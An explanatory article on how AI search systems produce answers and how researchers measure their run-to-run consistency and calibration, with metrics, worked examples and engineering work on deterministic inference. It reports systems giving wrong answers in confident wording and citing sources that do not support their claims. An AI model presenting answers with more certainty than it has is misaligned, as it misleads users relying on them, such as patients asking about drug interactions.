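# Consistency and calibration of confidence in AI search answers

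## How an AI search answer is produced

An AI search system finds web pages for a query and has a language model write an answer from them. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's main search page, which often shows an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above the ordinary results. Unlike a conventional search engine, which returns other people's pages, an AI search system returns its own text, normally written afresh for each query. As a result, the same question can produce different answers, and a wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a right one.

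An invented but ordinary case shows both. A woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks an AI search system whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. It answers that an occasional dose is usually safe. That evening her husband types the same question into the same system. It answers that ibuprofen is not recommended with lisinopril, because the pair can strain the kidneys, and that paracetamol is the better choice. Each answer is a neat paragraph with links, and neither expresses doubt. If only one of them had asked, nothing on the screen would have hinted at the other answer. A run is one submission of a query together with the answer that comes back, so the couple made two runs.

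### From the question to the pages

Google describes the steps to developers who connect its Gemini models to its search engine. The model analyses the prompt, determines whether a search could improve the answer, writes one or more search queries, processes the results, and produces a response with links. Other products differ in the details, and the companies publish little more than an outline.

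AI search products sometimes answer without searching. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the product may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Otherwise the model answers from its training data. Kale's *Look It Up* reports tests from August 2026 in which four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered 288 questions about facts that had changed since their training, such as who now runs a given company. The models searched on between 87.5% and 93.9% of the questions, and got none right when they did not search.

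With AI Overviews, the query goes to a search engine in any case, and Google's systems determine whether to show a summary. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing one. The summary should add something to the ordinary results, and the company should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses".

The system next rewrites the question, so the search engine often receives something different from what the person typed. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing those results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025", a phrase the researcher never used. Location and saved memories can also affect the query, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants,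 ChatGPT may search for vegan ones. Google calls sending out several related queries at once "query fan-out". In its example for website owners, a question about fixing a weedy lawn leads to separate searches for the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds.

For the ibuprofen question, one run might search for "ibuprofen lisinopril interaction" and another for "safe painkillers with blood pressure medication". The first search would tend to return drug-interaction warnings, and the second general advice. The two answers could then differ because the model wrote them from different sources.

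The search engine then retrieves and ranks pages. Google uses the same core ranking systems for AI Overviews as for its ordinary results. However, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear in the first-page results shown alongside them. They took this as a sign that AI Overviews draw on a separate pool of sources. Fan-out may explain part of the difference, since a page can rank first for a query that the user never typed. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews and AI Mode, the company's more conversational search product, may use different models and techniques and so return different answers and links.

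Web pages are long and mostly irrelevant to the question, so a system typically passes on extracts. In its description, Google says only that its systems "review the specific information" in the retrieved pages. A comparison by Kale illustrates how much depends on this stage. Instead of using the models' built-in search, Kale took the top two Google results for each question, had the same model summarise only their titles and snippets, and supplied that summary as the material for the answer. Accuracy on the 288 questions rose from 61–71% to 85–91%. The models were the same, but the set-ups differed in several other ways, so this is not a clean test of search quality.

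Kale also had annotators sort wrong answers by the stage that failed. On questions about fixed historical facts, badly worded search queries caused 50% to 60% of the errors, depending on the model, and poor sources caused 23% to 40%. In only 11% to 17% of the errors did the model have the right evidence but still write a wrong answer. On questions about recent changes, poor sources caused about as many errors as poor queries.

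### Writing the answer

The question and the extracts go into the language model as one text, which the model extends one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose the answer so far reads "Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril is", and only three next words have a real chance: "usually" at 60%, "not" at 30%, and "best" at 10% (as in "best discussed with a pharmacist"). Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the software draws the next word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

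| Next word | T near 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usually | 100% | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| not | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| best | 0% | 2% | 10% | 19% |

At a temperature of 1, two runs would pick different words at this point 54% of the time. At 0.5, they would still differ 35% of the time. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search*, a guide for developers, recommends a temperature of 1.0 for answers that draw on search results.

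Each token drawn also affects the ones after it. Once the model has written "not", it will almost certainly continue with "recommended", then "because", then a reason. The finished text doesn't show these probabilities, so a sentence that began with a token that had a 30% chance of being drawn reads the same as one that began with a nearly certain token.

Sampling also affects the earlier stages, because the model writes the search queries. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) studied a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation, running each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, documents and settings. The same question still led to different searches and answers.

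A token's probability can understate how strongly a model leans towards an answer, because several words can carry the same meaning. If the 60% for "usually" were split evenly between "usually" and "generally", the model would lean towards "safe" just as strongly, though each token would have a probability of only 30%.

### Attaching the links

Finally, the system links parts of the answer to sources. In Google's developer version, each link includes the start and end positions of the characters it covers. In Google's example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The sentence about Spain's 2–1 win over England links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA.

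An older sample response in the Google Cloud guide, from a Gemini 2.0 model, also includes a confidence score for each pairing of a sentence with a source. In a weekend forecast for Chicago, the sentence about temperatures scores 0.87 against its source, and the sentence about a slight chance of rain scores 0.63 and 0.65 against its two sources. Both sentences are worded equally firmly, and the scores are in the accompanying data, not the text. They seem to measure how well a page supports a sentence, not whether the page is right.

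A link can also fail to support the sentence it accompanies. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) documents an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua several hours before the fight. Only one of the several sources it cited contained that claim, and it was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. OpenAI tells users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to check the source.

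### How a ranked list differs

Ordinary search results vary with time, location, personalisation and the search company's infrastructure (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026, *Ask Again*). AI search adds further variation. Grossman and colleagues sent 100 queries twice and compared the sources returned. On average, 78% of the distinct sources returned across a pair of runs appeared in both runs for Google's ranked list, compared with 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini.

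The larger difference is in who makes the claim. A ranked list makes no claim of its own about ibuprofen. It might show a hospital page that advises against the combination directly above a health magazine page that permits an occasional dose, each under its publisher's name, so the reader could see that the sources disagree and weigh them. An AI search system may retrieve the same two pages and return a single paragraph that follows one of them and omits the disagreement. Readers can still choose to see only links by using a Web filter, which Google describes in its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. The page also warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to ask several versions of their question.

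### Consistency, accuracy, calibration and tone

Consistency is how much the answers to the same question agree across runs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the word this way, measuring whether a model picks the same answer each time "regardless of correctness". Anyone can check consistency without knowing any pharmacology, but checking accuracy requires an outside standard, such as a pharmacist or a drug label.

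Consistency and accuracy are easy to confuse because they are related in one direction. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a system that keeps contradicting itself cannot be very accurate. But consistent answers can still be wrong. A system could return "usually safe" every time because the same poor page always tops the results. Answers can also differ without being wrong. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues note that an unstable answer may be listing several valid options. The ibuprofen answers are a bit like that, since a doctor might defend the first for a healthy forty-year-old and the second for someone with weak kidneys. The couple had no sign that the answer depended on such things.

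A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. An accurate system can still be badly calibrated. One that is right 90% of the time but always reports certainty is worse calibrated than one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence.

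An assured tone is only a feature of an answer's wording. It can differ from the system's confidence, though readers may well assume the two match. Google acknowledged in 2025 that AI Mode may sometimes "confidently present information that is inaccurate". The word "confidence" has three meanings here.

### Three senses of confidence

Stated confidence is the probability or grade of certainty that a system reports when asked how sure it is. Kale asked each model for a number between 0 and 1 alongside its answer. That number is generated text, like the answer, and Kale treats it as something to test against the results rather than assuming it measures the model's internal uncertainty.

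Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds to a reader, judged from its wording alone. "Ibuprofen is not recommended" expresses more confidence than "ibuprofen may be unwise." *MetaFaith* (2025) criticizes existing calibration methods for adjusting confidence to fit accuracy while ignoring the effect of assertive wording on how uncertain a model seems.

Internal confidence is how sure a model is of an answer, judged from its own behaviour. Researchers estimate it from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers. The second method avoids the problem of probability being split between different wordings of the same answer. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define internal confidence in terms of consistency, so that the more confident a model is, the less likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked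 again.

A system's internal confidence, the confidence it states and the confidence its wording conveys can all differ for one answer. Suppose the system answers "usually safe" in six runs out of ten, so its internal confidence is about 60%. It might state 90% when asked for a number, and the sentence on the screen, which has no hedge, conveys near certainty.

Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its internal state, a goal they call faithful uncertainty. This is easier to meet than calibration, because a faithful answer can still be wrong. If a model would repeat the same false claim in every run, stating it confidently is faithful, and they call the error an "honest mistake" that only better knowledge can correct. The ibuprofen answers don't meet even this easier goal, because the system would often have given a different answer and the wording didn't indicate that.

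People who build, study and sell these systems disagree about where the fault lies. Some see changing answers as an engineering fault that developers should trace and repair. Others think the deeper problem is training, which teaches models to sound sure whether or not they are. A third view is that accurate answers are enough if good pages support them and links let people check. Google's public documents come closest to stating this third view.

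## How consistency and calibration are measured

To measure consistency, a researcher needs repeated runs and a rule for deciding when two answers agree. Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure for each answer and a way to check which answers are right. Most studies treat the two separately, but enough disagreement between runs can prove that a system is overconfident, even when nobody knows the right answer.

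### Agreement between runs

The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, the share of all pairs of runs whose answers agree. Suppose someone asks the ibuprofen question ten times, and seven runs return "usually safe" while three return "not recommended". Ten runs make 45 pairs. The seven "usually safe" answers form 21 matching pairs and the three "not recommended" answers form 3, so pairwise agreement is 24/45, or 0.53.

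This figure estimates the chance that two people who ask the same thing, like the couple in the example, get the same answer. It drops quickly: if nine out of ten runs return the same answer, it is already down to 0.80. Its lowest possible value depends on how many answers the question allows. With only two possible answers, an even split over ten runs gives 0.44, so 0.5 is close to the worst possible score, whereas with dozens of possible answers it would indicate a strong favourite.

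Many AI search answers are lists, and two lists can partly agree. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity each of 200 questions 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. They used three measures to compare the lists. Suppose the question is what helps a sore back. One run lists walking, heat, paracetamol and massage, in that order. A later run lists heat, walking, paracetamol and yoga.

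The Jaccard index of two lists is the number of items that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. If two lists share three items and contain five distinct items in total, their index is 3/5, or 0.6. The index ignores the order of the items.

First-item agreement is 1 if both lists begin with the same item and 0 if they don't. Here it is 0, because one list starts with walking and the other with heat.

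Rank-biased overlap takes account of the whole order but gives most weight to the top. It comes from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, who wanted to compare lists that are incomplete or have only some members in common. The calculation goes down both lists together. At each depth, it takes the share of items that the two lists have in common so far:

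- top one: 0 of 1
- top two: 2 of 2
- top three: 3 of 3
- top four: 3 of 4

The score is a weighted average of these shares, with each weight p times the one before. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues set p at 0.7, so the share for the top item gets 30% of the weight, the share for the top two gets 21%, and the share for the top three gets 15%. Since the lists end at four items, the calculation assumes that the last share, 3/4, would stay the same in longer lists. The result is 0.61. If the later run had kept walking first and heat second and differed only in its last item, the Jaccard index would still be 0.6, but rank-biased overlap would be 0.91.

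Such scores depend on how synonyms and refusals are handled. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, so a program that treats them as two items will report disagreement where there is none. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had a language model extract the items and merge synonyms, and two annotators then checked 180 of the lists. They found no wrong first items, and errors in the full list in about 1% of cases. The researchers counted a refusal paired with a list as zero agreement.

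Estimates of consistency also become more accurate with more runs. With five runs of a question, the estimated rank-biased overlap differed from the value for all the runs by at least about 0.18 to 0.20 in one case in ten. With 25 runs, that margin fell to 0.07 or 0.08. Asking a question twice can show that answers change, but it gives little information about how often.

### Agreement in meaning

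When answers are full sentences, measuring consistency by word overlap can score a contradictory pair higher than a pair that agrees. "An occasional ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril" and "An occasional ibuprofen is not safe with lisinopril" contradict each other, but they share seven of their eight distinct words, a Jaccard index of 0.88. "People on lisinopril should avoid even occasional ibuprofen" means much the same as the second sentence, but those two share only three of 13 distinct words, an index of 0.23.

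Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Their measure, semantic entropy, has three steps. First, the model answers the same question several times. Second, a program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other as answers to a question about the capital of France. Third, the program adds up the probability of each group and computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread:

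semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all meanings. In an example by Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over exact wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33 because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer with a probability of 0.9.

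Someone testing a search product from outside can't see the probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested a version that counts the answers in each group instead, and it worked about as well. With that version, the seven-to-three split on ibuprofen has an entropy of 0.61. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings would have an entropy of 0.69.

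A model does the grouping, and researchers have compared its results with human judgements. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, and their program agreed with them 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports less encouraging results for two versions of the same kind of grouping, which scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement with a human rater, where 1 is a perfect match.

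### Calibration and discrimination

For calibration, each answer needs a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict, right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by confidence. It then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Bin k contains nₖ of the N answers, aₖ is the share of them that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with confidence cₖ on the horizontal axis and accuracy aₖ on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are well calibrated, and points below it are overconfident.

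The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, pᵢ, and the outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Neither of these directly measures discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

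Three hypothetical systems show how the measures differ. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 80 right. The first always reports 95% confidence, and the second always reports 80%. The third reports 95% on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% on the other 40, of which 23 are right.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
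| Always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 95% on 60 answers, 57.5% on 40 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The two-level system's AUROC comes from comparing each of its 80 right answers with each of its 20 wrong ones, which makes 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 969 pairs, and the two answers are tied in 562. Counting each tie as half gives 1,250 out of 1,600, or 0.78.

The system that always reports 80% gets a perfect ECE score, but its confidence figures don't show users which answers to check. With the two-level system, a user could accept the 95% answers, of which only three are wrong, and look up the rest. ECE cannot distinguish the two systems because it measures only whether average confidence matches accuracy within each bin. Yona and colleagues (2026) make this point with a system that reports 0.6 every time and is right 60% of the time, and they advise researchers to move away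 from ECE for this reason.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, separates all three systems. A system that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% scores 0.16. Reporting 95% instead adds the square of the 15-point gap, about 0.02. Sorting answers into safer and riskier ones, as the two-level system does, lowers the 0.16 by about 0.03. However, greater accuracy also improves the score. A system that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% scores 0.10, while a perfectly calibrated system that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. A good Brier score may therefore reflect accuracy more than calibration.

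AUROC, by contrast, does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so halving them all would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. It can also make a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones look impressive. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published work. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to discard about 28%.

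For search, it makes sense to report several measures together. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, ECE with ten bins, the Brier score and AUROC for models that search before answering. Its pilot study also reports the average confidence on wrong answers, counting only questions that every set-up compared got wrong. For the three imaginary systems, that average would be 95%, 80% and 63%. This measure is easy to understand and close to what worries people about these products, but a system could score perfectly on it by reporting zero confidence in every answer.

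### Where the confidence figures come from

The formulas require a confidence figure as input but don't specify how to get it. The four common ways to get one can give very different results for the same answer.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models available in 2024 on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the models had to give a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The stated confidence was almost always a multiple of five above 80, whether or not the letter was right. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine, the AUROC of this stated confidence was about 0.7. For the weakest models, it was barely above chance.

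Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model gave to the letter it chose. For every model, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o. The models' probabilities therefore contained usable information about likely errors that was mostly missing from their stated confidence. The method suits multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. In a written paragraph, the probability is spread over many possible wordings. Some companies also don't release token probabilities, so the study had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

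Repeated sampling avoids both problems but requires more runs. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines a model's internal confidence in an answer as one minus the share of other sampled answers that contradict it, and uses 20 extra answers per question. In the ten ibuprofen runs, an A answer agrees with six of the other nine, so its internal confidence is 0.67. A B answer agrees with two of the other nine, so its internal confidence is 0.22. The average over all ten is 0.53, the same as the pairwise agreement.

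The measured consistency of an AI search system depends on which steps the tester repeats. If the model receives the same extracts each time, variation between answers comes only from how the model writes them. Rerunning the whole query also captures variation in the searches and the pages they return. This test is closer to what users experience, but it measures the whole product rather than the model alone.

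The fourth method assigns a number to confidence expressed in words. The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues defines a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to its being true, judging only by the wording. A second language model estimates this probability in place of a reader. "He was born in 1961" should score near 1, and "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" should score much lower.

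Having a model judge how confident an answer sounds is the least reliable part of the measurement. *MetaFaith* tested several judge models and instructions on 300 answers with added hedges, using survey data on how sure people find each phrase. Scores from the best combination had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. With the instructions from the 2024 paper, the correlation was only 0.21, although that paper had reported good agreement with people in a smaller check. When Yona and colleagues had a model judge whether answers contradict each other, the resulting confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores from their own labels. Models seem to be much better at spotting contradictions than at judging how much doubt a person would find in an answer.

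In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models' hedges consistently indicate their internal confidence, without relying on human readers to interpret the hedges. For each phrase, such as "I think", they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. "I think" may therefore indicate a different degree of confidence in an answer about history than in one about science.

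### Scoring whether the wording fits

Once a claim has both a decisiveness score and an internal confidence, checking for faithful uncertainty is simple subtraction:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The average is over the claims in the answer. If every ibuprofen answer has a decisiveness of 0.95, an A answer scores 0.72 and a B answer scores 0.27. Too much or too little hedging lowers the score.

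A plain average of these scores would overrate confident models. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.9 if it repeated its answer 90% of the time. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this. It sorts answers into ten bins by internal confidence, averages faithfulness within each, and weights the bins equally. Under cMFG, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness rises evenly from near 0 in the lowest bin to near 1 in the highest. Both papers by Yona and colleagues therefore treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to internal confidence. Current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

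That reading is right for a model that always sounds sure, but not in general. Suppose a model hedges every claim equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5. The gap between wording and internal confidence is then at most 0.5 and averages 0.25, so its cMFG is 0.75. Its wording is as unrelated to its internal confidence as the always-sure model's, yet it outscores most real models. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 could therefore mean that a model has learned to hedge in the right places, or just that it hedges more. To help distinguish these cases, *MetaFaith* also reports the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, which hedging every claim equally cannot improve.

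### How contradictions prove overconfidence

Checking calibration normally requires knowing the right answers, but contradictions between runs can show overconfidence without them. Suppose a system answers the same question ten times, giving answer A seven times and answer B three times, each with 95% confidence, and A and B cannot both be right. Accuracy over the ten runs is 70% if A is right, 30% if B is right, and zero if both are wrong. It is therefore at most 70%, so the system was overconfident on this question by at least 25 percentage points.

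If the most common answer appears in a share m of the runs, accuracy across those runs can't exceed m. Any average confidence above m is therefore too high by at least the difference.

A single question doesn't show that the system is badly calibrated overall, since even a well-calibrated system will be too sure of some answers. The same reasoning does work for a set of questions. Suppose a tester asks each of 500 questions ten times and finds that the most common answer appears in 80% of the runs on average. Accuracy over the set is then at most 80%, so if average confidence is 95%, ECE must be at least 0.15, however the tester draws the bins.

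The argument depends on three conditions that often matter in AI search. The answers must be mutually exclusive, which the two ibuprofen answers may not be. The correct answer must also stay the same between runs, which rules out questions such as the score of a match in progress. Finally, the system must report a confidence level. If it only words its answer confidently, the 95% is a judge's estimate based on the wording, with all the weaknesses of that method.

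Consistency doesn't show that an answer is correct. If all ten runs return the same answer, they could all be right or all be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Semantic entropy can detect this kind of error, but not a misconception that the model absorbed in training and repeats every time.

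An error of that kind passes every test based on repetition. Pairwise agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0.

Still, consistency is some evidence that an answer is right. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. They had the models answer from memory because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the source passages. AI search systems do have source passages, and a bad page can mislead every run in the same way, so the 0.79 figure may not hold for them.

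### Long answers

These measurements are easiest when an answer is a name or a date. An AI search answer is more often a paragraph with several claims, but ECE and the Brier score in their usual form require each answer to be marked right or wrong. If four claims out of five are right, a strict grader marks the answer wrong and a lenient one marks it right, so the same system can look overconfident or well calibrated depending on the grader.

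Comparing long answers for consistency is also awkward. The rule that two answers must imply each other is strict enough to separate "not recommended" from "not recommended, take paracetamol instead", because the shorter answer doesn't imply the longer. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which their program separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from answers that gave the exact day, and so wrongly flagged a correct answer. Counting only contradictions, as Yona and colleagues do, avoids this problem but can miss important omissions. An answer that leaves out a kidney warning doesn't contradict one that includes it, though the difference may matter a good deal to the patient.

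One remedy is to score individual claims instead of whole answers. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they measured the semantic entropy of the answers. Regenerating the biographies would not have worked, because one version might cover a person's family and another their career. In an AI search system, though, each question could trigger a new search, so the test would no longer repeat the original run.

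*MetaFaith* asks the original question 20 more times and checks each claim against the new answers. A new answer counts as consistent if it supports the claim, as inconsistent if it doesn't, and as half if the judge model cannot classify it. An answer that doesn't mention the claim therefore counts as inconsistent. If the kidney warning appeared in the original answer but in none of the 20 new ones, the system's internal confidence in it would be 0, even though no answer contradicted it.

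### The choice of bins

ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a system reports 81% confidence on 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 89% on another 50, of which 37 are right. It reports higher confidence on the group with more wrong answers. With bins ten points wide, all 100 answers fall between 80% and 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, and ECE is 0. With bins five points wide, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE is 0.15.

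Wide bins are a particular problem for stated confidence. If nearly every figure is a multiple of five above 80, as Bentegeac and colleagues found, most of a ten-bin scale is empty and ECE does little more than compare average confidence with average accuracy. Narrow bins can hold too few answers. A bin with four answers can only show an accuracy of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated system that reports 80% will appear miscalibrated. Bentegeac and colleagues used bins that adapt to where the answers lie, which helps with the empty bins, but readers can't directly compare results from studies that use different bins.

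Bins with few answers matter more for cMFG because it weights all bins equally. If a model would repeat most of its answers almost every time, a handful of answers in the lowest bins can change the overall score.

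## The view that changing answers are an engineering fault

Many engineers think an answer that changes from run to run is a bug whose causes developers can trace and mostly remove. The best-known statement of this view is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025. The post rejects the "defeatism" of developers who dismiss small differences between runs because language models are already probabilistic.

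Repeatable answers make testing easier, because a developer who changes a system and gets a different answer needs to know whether the change caused it. Repeatable answers also make auditing possible. Suppose a patient complains that an AI search system told him to take ibuprofen with lisinopril. An investigator who types in the same question may get the opposite advice and learn nothing about the complaint. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that outsiders can't verify a model's output by running it again if the output changes by itself.

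Another objection to changing answers is that they lead to unequal treatment. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, gives the example of two customers who ask a bank's assistant how to close a savings account. They word the question differently and get different instructions. In banking, law or health care, such differences could mislead customers and expose the company to legal claims.

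An auditor needs to replay one past run exactly, while equal treatment requires that two people who ask on different days, perhaps in different words, get the same advice. Engineers are much closer to achieving exact replay than equal treatment.

### Sampling and rounding

Sampling is the most obvious cause of variation and the easiest to remove. The software picks tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a model call is repeatable if the seed, the model, its input, the settings and the numerical computation all stay the same. Developers can instead set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token.

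In practice, answers still vary at temperature zero because the numerical computation changes from run to run. Computers store most numbers with limited precision. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a machine keeps only three significant digits, so it stores the sum of 1230 and 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. The exact sum of 1230, 23.4 and 23.4 is 1276.8. If the same machine adds them from left to right, it rounds 1253.4 to 1250, then 1273.4 to 1270. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and the total rounds to 1280. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different sums.

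A common explanation for the changing order is that the many cores of a graphics chip work in parallel and finish unpredictably. The post rejects this. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip gave identical results every time, and a language model normally generates text without any operation that depends on which core finishes first. The post instead traces the variation to the number of requests that a server handles together:

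1. A server groups requests from different users into a batch, because this uses the chip more efficiently. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is.
2. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can work through whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so several cores each add up part of a sum and then combine the parts.
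3. A different division means a different order of addition, and so slightly different rounding.
4. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one comes out ahead. The rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. But users can't see or control each other's requests, so the output appears to each of them to vary at random.

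To see how much this matters, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". Both are true. The test counted any difference in wording, which is a much stricter standard than a difference in meaning, so the 80 texts are not necessarily 80 different accounts of his life.

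### Batch invariance and its cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The simplest way to ensure this is to always divide the work the same way, even when another way would be faster. Thinking Machines Lab had to make three operations batch-invariant. The hardest was attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. A standard kernel might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, or into some other number of parts, depending on the load. The new kernel always splits it into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

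The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM-42* that guaranteeing repeatable answers slows the system for everyone, though few need the guarantee. In their test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable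 answers skip the check.

By November 2026, the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic had shrunk so much that speed was no longer a strong argument against it. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from software that switches between them as the load changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernel in advance. On two open models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs.

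Those built-in modes may work for one model and fail for another. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them by varying the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computations. Most configurations gave identical numbers throughout on a Llama model, but every configuration produced some mismatches on a Gemma model.

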